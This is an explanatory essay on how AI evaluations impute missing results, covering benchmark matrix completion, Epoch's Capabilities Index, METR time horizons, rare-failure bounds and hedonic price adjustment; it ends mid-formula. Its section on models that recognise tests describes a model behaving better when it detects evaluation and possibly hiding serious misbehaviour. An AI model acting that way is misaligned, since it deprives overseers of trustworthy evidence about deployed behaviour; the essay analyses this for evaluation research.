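Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public results for 188 models on 316 benchmarks. They found scores for 4,493 of the 59,408 model-benchmark pairs (7.6%). To get a denser grid, they merged near-duplicates and kept only models with at least 15 results and benchmarks with at least 8. The May 2026 version of the grid has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in 2,604 of its 11,172 cells (23.3%). Their tool, BenchPress, predicts the rest, so 76.7% of the completed grid is imputed.

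Popular models have results on popular benchmarks, but there are almost none for little-known models on little-known benchmarks. A few cells have no true value to predict. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo cannot process images, but the grid includes a cell for its score on OmniDocBench, a test of reading document images.

### A grid small enough to fill by hand

Matrix completion means predicting the empty cells of a table from the filled ones. It works well when the table has low rank, meaning that a few numbers per row and per column are enough to reproduce it. In the table below, nobody has run Model C on the second coding test.

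| | Science | Mathematics | Coding 1 | Coding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 40 | 56 |
| Model B | 60 | 45 | 40 | 52 |
| Model C | 40 | 30 | 35 | ? |

In a rank-1 table, each score is the product of one number for the model and one for the test. If the models' numbers are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and the tests' numbers are 100, 75, 50 and 70, the products match every science and mathematics score and both of Model A's coding scores. The predicted score for Model C on Coding 2 is then 0.4 × 70 = 28.

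The other coding scores don't fit. Model B scored 40 and 52, but the products are 30 and 42, so it is 10 points better on both coding tests than its general level implies. Model C is 15 points better on Coding 1. A second pair of numbers can represent this strength:

score = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

Each model has its own a values, and each test has its own b values. If a₂ is 0 for Model A, 10 for Model B and 15 for Model C, and b₂ is 1 for the coding tests and 0 for the others, the formula reproduces all 11 known scores. The table then has rank 2, and the prediction for the empty cell rises from 28 to 43.

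The whole increase comes from one result, Model C's score on Coding 1. Without it, the table would contain no evidence that Model C is good at coding.

### How BenchPress fills the grid

Real scores never fit such a pattern exactly, so BenchPress looks for the numbers that come closest:

1. It converts each percentage s to log(s / (100 − s)). This spreads out scores near 0 and 100, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 60%.
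2. It rescales each benchmark to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. It gives each model and each benchmark an average level, then adds a rank-2 correction like the one above. It finds the models' numbers while holding the benchmarks' numbers fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. A penalty on large numbers limits how closely it can fit noise.
4. It converts the predictions back to the original scale.

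Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose rank 2 because it gave the lowest error on scores they had hidden. They also found that two factors explained 91% to 98% of the variation among models in parts of the grid with no gaps. This second finding is weaker evidence because those parts are small. One covers 42 models on four benchmarks, and another covers six models on 13 benchmarks. With only six models, two factors would explain more than half of the variation even in random scores.

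### How accurate the predictions are

| Test of BenchPress | Median error, points | Known scores counted as zero error |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each model's scores hidden | 4.6 | No |
| Only five chosen benchmarks known | 3.93 | Yes |
| Only five cheap benchmarks known | 4.55 | Yes |
| New model, one score known | 9.20 | Yes |
| New model, five scores known | 4.83 | Yes |
| New model, ten scores known | 2.57 | Yes |

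The first figure is the most informative because it covers only scores that were not given to BenchPress. Some of the 4.6-point error comes from variation in the scores themselves. A model's score can change by 1 to 3 points between identical runs, and by more than 5 when evaluators use different testing software.

The 3.93 figure is too low an estimate of BenchPress's error on a new model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos picked the five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) because they gave the lowest error on this same grid. They also counted the scores on those five as predictions with no error, and these could make up as many as 420 of the 2,604 scores (16%). If there are 420, then 3.93 is only about the 40th percentile of the real prediction errors.

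Counting known scores as zero error matters even more in the test on new models. This test covered 27 models, each with more than 20 known scores, and used only earlier models to predict them. If BenchPress already has ten of a model's 21 scores, ten of the 21 errors are zero, and the median is the smallest of the 11 errors on predicted scores. The drop in median error from 4.83 to 2.57 therefore overstates how much five more results improve the predictions.

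BenchPress ordered 92.1% of model pairs correctly when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points. In some of these pairs, one score was measured and only the other was predicted. For all pairs that were not tied, the figure was 83.8%. Given the number of pairs in each group, these figures imply that BenchPress ordered only about 56% of the closer pairs correctly, which is little better than chance. This estimate is rough because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks, but it suggests that predicted scores are a poor way to choose between closely matched models.

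A median also gives little information about the worst predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used medians because a few large misses would have dominated an average. Errors were smaller for models and benchmarks that had many known scores and closely resembled others in the grid. They estimated each prediction's reliability from these factors and from how much different prediction methods disagreed. The median error was 1.83 points for the 20% of predictions they rated most reliable. An evaluator with a limited budget could accept those predictions and run the tests whose predictions look doubtful.

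A language model can also predict missing scores. GPT-5.5 did so with a median error of 3.50 points when given the results of up to five similar models on the target benchmark. When the researchers removed the names of the models and benchmarks, its error rose to 4.70, about the same as BenchPress's. GPT-5.5 may have memorized some published scores, so the 3.50 doesn't show how well it would predict an unpublished result.

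### Results missing for a reason

All of these tests hide published scores, but the scores that need predicting are unpublished. The test errors are a fair estimate of the errors on unpublished scores only if the two groups are alike. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, note that standard methods assume entries are missing at random. Benchmark results are not missing at random, since developers choose which ones to announce.

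For example, a developer runs a new model on 20 benchmarks. The model scores 8 points above its general level on ten of them and 8 points below on the other ten. The developer publishes only the first ten. BenchPress would treat the extra 8 points as general ability, so its predictions for the unpublished ten would be about 16 points too high. An analyst who checked the method by hiding some of the published scores would find almost no error.

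Real selection is probably milder, but developers have a lot of influence over this grid. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say in one place that about half of the scores come from outside the model's developer, and in another that about four in five come from the developer's own materials. When sources disagreed, they preferred the developer's launch announcement to independent leaderboards. They acknowledge that developers' figures may be too optimistic.

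Other missing scores are easier to predict than the published ones. Developers have little reason to run a leading model on an old test where it would score close to 100%, or a tiny model on a very hard test where it would score close to zero. Predictions in these cases will probably be nearly right. The typical error on missing scores could therefore be larger or smaller than 4.6 points, and testing more predictions against published scores can't show which.

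BenchPress also works on results from HELM, where Stanford researchers run the tests themselves. This is good evidence that the low-rank pattern is not just a product of selective reporting, but it doesn't show that BenchPress can predict the results a developer left out. The direct check would be to run the tests for perhaps 100 of the 8,568 empty cells, chosen at random, and compare the scores with the predictions.

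Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that BenchPress can't reliably predict scores for a model whose strengths and weaknesses have no close match in the grid. This is a serious limit for safety testing. Such predictions assume that a new model resembles earlier ones, so an evaluator who wants to know whether it is unexpectedly good at finding software vulnerabilities has to run the test.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

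Epoch AI deals with the same gaps without filling in any cells. In its Capabilities Index, a model's expected score on a benchmark is a logistic, or S-shaped, function of the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D, and slope, α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 150 on the index should therefore score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

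Epoch estimates every C, D and α together from the recorded scores. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 160 is half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, where 1 is full marks. Scores outside that range carry little information about capability. For example, a model at 165 on the index should score 98.4% on ARC-AGI and a model at 170 should score 99.4%, so random variation in one result could easily hide the five-point difference. Models that qualify keep all their scores, including the extreme ones.

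Epoch publishes a 90% credible interval for each model. If the formula and the other assumptions are right, the model's capability has a 90% probability of lying inside it. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch fixed their values, and each of the other intervals describes a model's position relative to those two. The intervals account for the noise in each benchmark and for a small number of results, but not for selective reporting or the possibility that one number isn't enough to describe a model.

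### Comparing models that share few tests

The index contains no imputed results, but comparisons between models can still depend on imputation. In a simplified case, Model P's only result is 59% on WeirdML, Model Q's only result is 72% on ARC-AGI, and both models score 150 on the index. Rating them equal amounts to predicting that Model P, which has not been run on ARC-AGI, would score 72% there. That prediction depends on the results of other models that took both tests.

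Such comparisons are hard to avoid because the data are sparse. Researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks when they introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. That is 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, or about seven scores per model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some values on the cybersecurity version of the index come from only a few tests.

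The original version of the method fitted the data fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Its capability estimates also closely tracked METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete. But some errors followed a pattern. The method predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, and too high a score for several Claude models on GeoBench, which uses images. If a Claude model has a coding result and no image result, its index value will therefore tend to be too high. Developers can affect a model's position by choosing which results to report, without misreporting any score.

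Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on Epoch's separate index for software engineering. Which model looks better overall therefore depends on the mix of tests each has taken. BenchPress's second factor captures some of this variation, since it separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research.

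A model's index value can also change without a new test of that model. New results for other models change the estimates of how hard the benchmarks are, which can change the value of every model tested on them. On 23 October 2026, the general index listed GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166, two or three points above Lee's figures. Epoch may have added results for these two models, but new results for other models could also have raised their values.

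### A tie on the index and a gap at work

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models were given 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model had a workspace, a Google account, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt at each task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the share of rubric items that the work satisfied, judged by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, consistent with their similar positions on the index.

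*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on hand-graded tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied at the top of the index. No model met the employee standard on any task. That result depends partly on the choice of tasks, because Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it.

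The hand-graded study would have been more useful than the index for choosing a model for Epoch's work, but it is weaker evidence that the index is wrong. If Epoch's tasks had ARC-AGI's slope, the difference between 65% and 82% would correspond to about 4 points on the index, and if they had WeirdML's slope, about 11. A rough tie is compatible with a true gap of 4 points if the credible intervals are wide enough.

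The 17-point gap is also uncertain. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the standard error would be about 7.5 points. The true gap could then be anywhere from near zero to more than 30 points.

Another test of professional work gives a different ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. Epoch's tasks involve a lot of coding and data analysis, so both rankings may be right for different kinds of work.

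The tie on the index and the gap on Epoch's tasks don't show that the index mishandles missing results. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 had been run on exactly the same benchmarks, they could still have differed on Epoch's tasks because the benchmarks measure something else, which would be a problem of validity. To find out how much error comes from the missing results, Epoch would have to run each model on the benchmarks that only the other has been run on, and see whether they still tie.

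## Estimates beyond what was tested

An evaluator can check a predicted benchmark result by running the benchmark. Other estimates can't be checked this way. Some, of which METR's time horizon is the best known, concern tasks longer than any in the test suite. Others are forecasts of rare misbehaviour in millions of conversations that haven't happened yet.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

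The time horizon expresses a model's ability as a task length, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It does not measure how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which uses mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable time for a task, it uses an expert's or researcher's estimate, or the time from a quality check.
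2. The model attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. People review attempts that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the model's predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

4. METR reads the horizon off the curve. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

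| Part of the calculation | Status |
|---|---|
| Human time, when professionals completed the task | Observed, but leaves out failed attempts |
| Human time, when nobody completed it under timed conditions | Imputed |
| Pass or fail on each attempt | Observed |
| Chance of success at lengths between the tested tasks | Imputed from the curve |
| Chance of success beyond the longest task | Imputed from the curve, with no results to check it |

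METR has measured human times for most of its tasks, but the gaps are concentrated among the longest ones. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced a suite of 228 tasks in January 2026, notes that only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, so the other 26 (84%) were imputed.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a language model's estimates of how long tasks take humans. A single curve fits its results well, but that isn't evidence that the estimates are right, because if every estimate were twice as long, the curve would shift to the right and fit just as well.

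### Doubling the estimated times

Suppose a suite has four equally weighted groups of tasks. Professionals took one hour on the first group and two hours on the second. Nobody timed the other two groups, but a researcher estimated them at 8 and 16 hours. A model passes 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of its attempts on the four groups. The table shows the horizons from the logistic curve for different values of the two estimates, with the model's results unchanged.

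| Estimated times for the two long groups | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 hours | 2.8 hours | 1.50 hours |
| 8 and 16 hours | 4.0 hours | 1.55 hours |
| 16 and 32 hours | 5.7 hours | 1.57 hours |

Doubling the estimates raises the 50% horizon by 41% but barely changes the 80% horizon, which depends mainly on the short tasks that people timed. The effect on METR's real figures should be smaller, because only 26 of its 228 tasks are long ones with estimated times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that cutting every human time above eight hours to exactly eight lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15% and changed the 80% horizons less.

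Errors in the recorded lengths of long tasks can also distort the trend, because they affect new models much more than old ones. A model that fails nearly everything over an hour gets about the same horizon whether a task's recorded length is 10 hours or 20. Tom Cunningham raised this point and warned that it could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025, according to a colleague writing for METR who was one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors.

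### How precise the horizons are

In January 2026, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. METR calculates the interval by resampling families of similar tasks, the tasks within them and the model's attempts, but it treats the time each task takes a human as exact.

In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in the human task times. This widened the intervals by only 14%, because random errors on different tasks partly cancel. The errors would not cancel if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or all unusually slow. If they differed from the average by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from about 140 to 740 minutes, a range as wide as the published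 interval.

Two further corrections change the horizons in opposite directions. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, since a task that defeats some professionals is probably longer than an estimate based only on successful attempts. Correcting for random error in the human times lowers horizons, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too long. METR estimates that 80% of its estimated times are within a factor of four of the true time. A simulation to remove this error lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers that figure very uncertain and could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

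METR has also had to correct how it fits the curve. Until 3 March 2026, its fitting procedure penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. This raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and generally lowered 80% horizons. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, based on METR's data file as it stood in October, gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4), down from 5.3 in January. The correction probably explains most of that change.

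The curve can give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the best-fitting curve is steeper without the easy failures and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* suspected that surprisingly low scores on much shorter tasks had similarly produced the figure in that title, which is more than 800,000 years.

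### The end of the task suite

A time horizon is best supported when the suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so more than half of that interval lies beyond anything METR tested. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

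With so few hard tasks, a handful of results can change the horizon a lot. About 15% of the tasks are public, and excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from its high scores on a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of curve. METR tried about ten reasonable alternatives for Opus 4.6, and the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. The version that best predicted results on unseen task families gave every model the same slope, which suggests METR has too few tasks to estimate a separate slope for each model.

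When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. A model this strong passes most of the long tasks, so the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50% depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve.

### What METR has published since August 2026

METR's later evaluations relied less on the old suite. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In its November summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based that judgment primarily on the training contest and on information from Anthropic, so readers can check little of it against test results.

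The problem is greater in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal information about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

On 20 November, METR updated the time-horizon chart in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new task suite includes more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in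 The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months.

A 40-hour week is two and a half times the old suite's 16-hour limit. Longer tasks address that limit because a model can now fail them. They also make human times harder to measure, since each task would take a professional days or weeks. METR may therefore rely more on estimated times as its suite improves.

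Some of the new work is not graded automatically. METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These scores are observed, but they are slow to collect. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

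### Critics of the measure

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether equal steps on the time scale represent equal progress. It refits results for 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

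In METR's January estimates, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for an early GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a logarithmic scale, most of that increase was within the flat stretch, so progress between those two models may look faster than it was. Fithian's refitted horizons also performed better when he tested them on results left out of the fit.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the time horizons are far too long for real work and compares them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Naam puts the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours for 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

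The 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index into time horizons, not from a METR measurement, which adds a second imputation to the first. That conversion could account for part of the gap. But OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, and a difference this large is unlikely to come from curve fitting alone. The bigger cause is probably validity, since work inside a company is messier and harder to check than a self-contained task.

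METR largely agrees about that limitation. It says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that its human times are like those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. It also found that models do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when the work is scored automatically. Horizons also vary greatly by field. According to a METR researcher, they were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software.

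The author's main defence is that the growth rate matters more than any one model's horizon. This is a good reply to errors that affect all horizons equally. If every estimated horizon were twice its true value, models would reach any given length one doubling later than estimated, about four months at METR's estimated rate for models since 2023. ErnestScribbler's results support this defence, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to harder tasks, which would affect the growth rate. Fithian's finding is also a problem for the growth rate, at least over the period when leading models were crossing the flat stretch.

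Forecasts that extend the trend need further assumptions. The author notes that, in the AI Futures Project's model, changing the assumed rate at which doublings get easier can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. There is little data for estimating that rate.

### No failures in n trials

A 50% horizon is of little use for behaviour that should almost never happen. The same author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. A standard result in statistics gives a similar number.

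Suppose that a model shows no harmful behaviour in n independent trials. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If 300 trials produce no harmful replies, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is 1%. With 10,000 such trials, the bound is 0.03%, which still allows 30,000 harmful replies in 100 million uses. An evaluator would need three million such trials to lower the bound to one in a million.

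The bound assumes that the trials are independent. Petri's 1,086 scores for each model came from 181 seed instructions. If all the scores were clean and treated as independent, the bound would be 0.28%. If they were all clean but the six scores from each seed always matched, there would effectively be only 181 trials, and the bound would be 1.7%. The bound also assumes that the judge detects every harmful reply. If it detects only a fraction q of them, the bound becomes 3/(qn), so a judge that catches half of the harmful replies doubles the bound.

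The 3/n bound requires assuming that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the model will receive in use. It doesn't require any assumption about which prompts are dangerous or how dangerous they are.

### Forecasting from the tail

Counting failures discards information about how likely each prompt was to cause one. Two prompts may both produce a safe reply when tested, even if one produces a harmful reply once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses these chances, called elicitation probabilities, to forecast how risk grows as a model is used more. An evaluator can estimate them by sampling many replies to each prompt. For one exact reply, the evaluator can multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word in the reply.

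The forecast fits a distribution to the highest probabilities (the tail) and extends it to a larger number of prompts. The following example uses a simplified tail.

| Prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | Observed |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Observed |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Observed |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 | Forecast |

In the observed range, ten times as many prompts means the highest probability of the harmful reply is ten times as large. If that pattern continued beyond this range to 1,000 times as many prompts, one prompt would produce the harmful reply 1% of the time. If users shared this prompt and tried it 300 times, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be 95%.

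If each of the 10 million prompts were used once, the same pattern would imply about one harmful reply at most. The 3/n bound from 10,000 clean replies would allow up to 3,000. The forecast is thousands of times more precise because it assumes the tail keeps its shape.

Small errors in that shape grow quickly. If the highest probability rose fivefold instead of tenfold with each tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast would be about 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 100. Missing a separate kind of prompt would be worse. If one prompt in 100,000 used a trick that always produced a harmful reply, a random test of 10,000 prompts would have a 90% chance of including none of them, so the fitted tail would probably not reflect them. In 10 million uses, they would cause about 100 harmful replies. The 3/n bound would still hold, since it allows 3,000.

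*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* acknowledges related weaknesses. It proposes checking the fit of each distribution, modelling whether the test set captures the tail, and adding uncertainty estimates to the forecasts. It also suggests drawing test prompts from earlier real use or a small beta test, so that they resemble future prompts. A developer could keep recording the highest elicitation probability after release and update the forecast as use grows.

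Another approach is to search for prompts that produce the behaviour. Like Petri's audits, a search can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens in ordinary use. A developer deciding whether to release a model would still need to forecast that rate.

### When models recognise the test

Both the bound and the forecast assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in use. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, running more trials gives a more precise estimate of its behaviour in tests but doesn't reduce the difference between that behaviour and its behaviour in use.

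Suppose that recognising the test affects a model's choices in 43% of 10,000 trials, the rate the judge reported for Mythos 5.2, and that the model always behaves well in those trials. Only the other 5,700 trials are informative about real use, so if no misbehaviour is observed, the upper bound on its rate is 0.053% instead of 0.03%. The difference is modest, but the calculation assumes that recognition is unrelated to temptation. A scenario that offers an unusually good opportunity to misbehave may also look unusually artificial. If the model recognised every such scenario, the test would provide no evidence about how it behaves when such an opportunity is real, and more trials of the same kind would not help.

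Fitting the tail doesn't correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. If recognising a test makes the model 100 times less likely to give each harmful reply, all the observed probabilities in the example fall by that factor. The ratios between them don't change, so the fit looks just as good, but the forecast for 10 million prompts becomes 1 in 10,000 when the true figure is 1 in 100.

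Replaying prompts from real use should help, because they give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. A developer could also measure how often a milder behaviour occurs in tests and in real use, if it is common enough to measure in both. If that behaviour were twice as common in real use as in tests, the developer might double the forecast for a rare and serious one. That adjustment would itself be an imputation, because it assumes the same ratio holds for both behaviours, and a model may hide serious misbehaviour more carefully than mild misbehaviour.

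## Adjusting scores for style, quality and changes of test

Evaluators and statistical offices also adjust recorded results, because two results may not be comparable. A new television can cost more than an old one because it is better, and a chatbot can win more votes because its answers are longer. Hedonic adjustment and its AI counterparts use regression to remove the effects of such differences, so the adjusted figure is partly imputed even though the original numbers were observed.

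### A television that costs five times as much

When a product leaves the shops, BLS's price collector picks a similar one to replace it. Nobody collected the replacement's price in the earlier month, so hedonic adjustment estimates it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI* gives an example in which a 42-inch plasma television at $1,250 replaces a 27-inch tube television at $250. BLS fits a regression to the prices of many televisions:

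ln(price) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

Each x is a feature, and its coefficient b estimates how much that feature adds to the logarithm of the price. To estimate the new set's earlier price, BLS adds up the coefficients for the features that differ, raises e to that sum and multiplies the old set's price by the result.

| Feature | Old set | New set | Added to log price | Multiplies price by |
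|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Tube | Plasma | 0.725 | 2.06 |
| Screen size | 27 inches | 42 inches | 0.745 | 2.11 |
| Picture | Extended definition | High definition | 0.221 | 1.25 |

Together, the three differences make the new set worth about 5.4 times as much as the old one.

| Price | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Old television, earlier month | $250.00 | Observed |
| New television, earlier month | $1,345.02 | Imputed |
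| New television, current month | $1,250.00 | Observed |

The index compares the last two prices and records a fall of 7.1%. Without the adjustment, it would record a rise of 400%.

The imputed price is much less precise than it looks. The t-statistic for plasma is 9.81, which implies a standard error of about 0.074. A 95% interval for that coefficient alone puts the earlier price between about $1,160 and $1,550, so the price change could be anywhere from a 7% rise to a 20% fall. Pricing more televisions would not average out this error, because BLS applies the same coefficient whenever a plasma set replaces a tube set.

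The last step of the arithmetic also affects the result. In another example, a $30 long-sleeved cotton shirt replaces a $20 short-sleeved cotton-blend shirt, and the coefficients are 0.15 for the sleeves and 0.25 for the cotton. BLS multiplies $20 by e^0.40 to get $29.84, which leaves a price rise of $0.16. On an older version of the page, BLS instead attributed 40% of the $10 difference to quality, which left a rise of $6. The television example was the same on both versions, so the $6 was probably a mistake in the explanation rather than a former method.

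### Objections to hedonic adjustment

A regression can value only recorded features. If a new television also has better sound but the data don't include sound quality, the adjustment is too small and the index rises too much. Liegey (2002), in *Hedonic Quality Adjustments in the U.S. CPI*, notes that brand can stand in for unmeasured qualities such as good manufacturing, although some buyers also pay for prestige. A regression also can't value a feature that every product has. All early DVD players offered digital playback, for example, so comparing their prices couldn't show what it was worth.

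The economists Tim Erickson and Ariel Pakes proposed a partial solution in 2011. Brown and Smucker (2024) applied it to televisions in *Alternative data sources for high-tech products in the CPI*. If a television cost more last month than its listed features would predict, it probably has some unlisted advantage. The method uses televisions still on sale to estimate how such gaps change over a month, then adjusts the predicted prices of those no longer sold. It needs the prices of continuing products to vary, so Brown and Smucker don't use it for mobile phone plans, whose prices change mainly when a new plan replaces an old one.

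The value of a feature also changes over time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had to rerun its computer regressions very often, and a major new chip required what analysts called a bridge regression. They pooled computers with the old and new chips and dropped many other features to isolate the difference the chip made. BLS has since changed its method for computers, which it lists under cost-based adjustments as of August 2025. Brown and Smucker re-estimate their regressions every month.

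Analysts have to choose which features to include, and their choice affects the coefficients. Large refrigerators tend to be of certain types, so a regression that included both capacity and type estimated neither effect precisely. The analysts therefore dropped type. Liegey defends such choices on the grounds that analysts test how closely the features are correlated and whether the estimates make sense. The final refrigerator model explained 95% of the variation in log prices, though a good fit doesn't show that each coefficient is right.

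Liegey reports that hedonic adjustment moves price indexes in both directions. It reduced the growth of the computer index by 6.5% a year in the period of 1998 that BLS studied, but BLS estimated that it would have raised the audio index by about 1.4% that year. If analysts were choosing features to make inflation look low, the adjustments should mostly lower the indexes. A 2021 study that Brown and Smucker cite found that quality adjustments of all kinds have lowered the growth of the whole consumer price index by only 0.04% a year since 1999.

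The same study found less support for the television adjustments. An index that compared only identical televisions fell 1.38% a year faster than the published one. The study suggested that if the gap came from quality improvements the adjustments had missed, BLS would do better to drop them.

### Length control and style control

An early AI counterpart is AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. Because the judge favoured longer answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preferences from the length difference and other factors, then calculated what the preferences would be if the lengths were equal. The length-controlled win rate is therefore a second imputation on top of the judge's verdicts.

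Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, uses people's votes instead. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The basic ranking uses a Bradley–Terry model, in which each model has a strength β:

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B

LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site at the time, added style control in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the extended formula:

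log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

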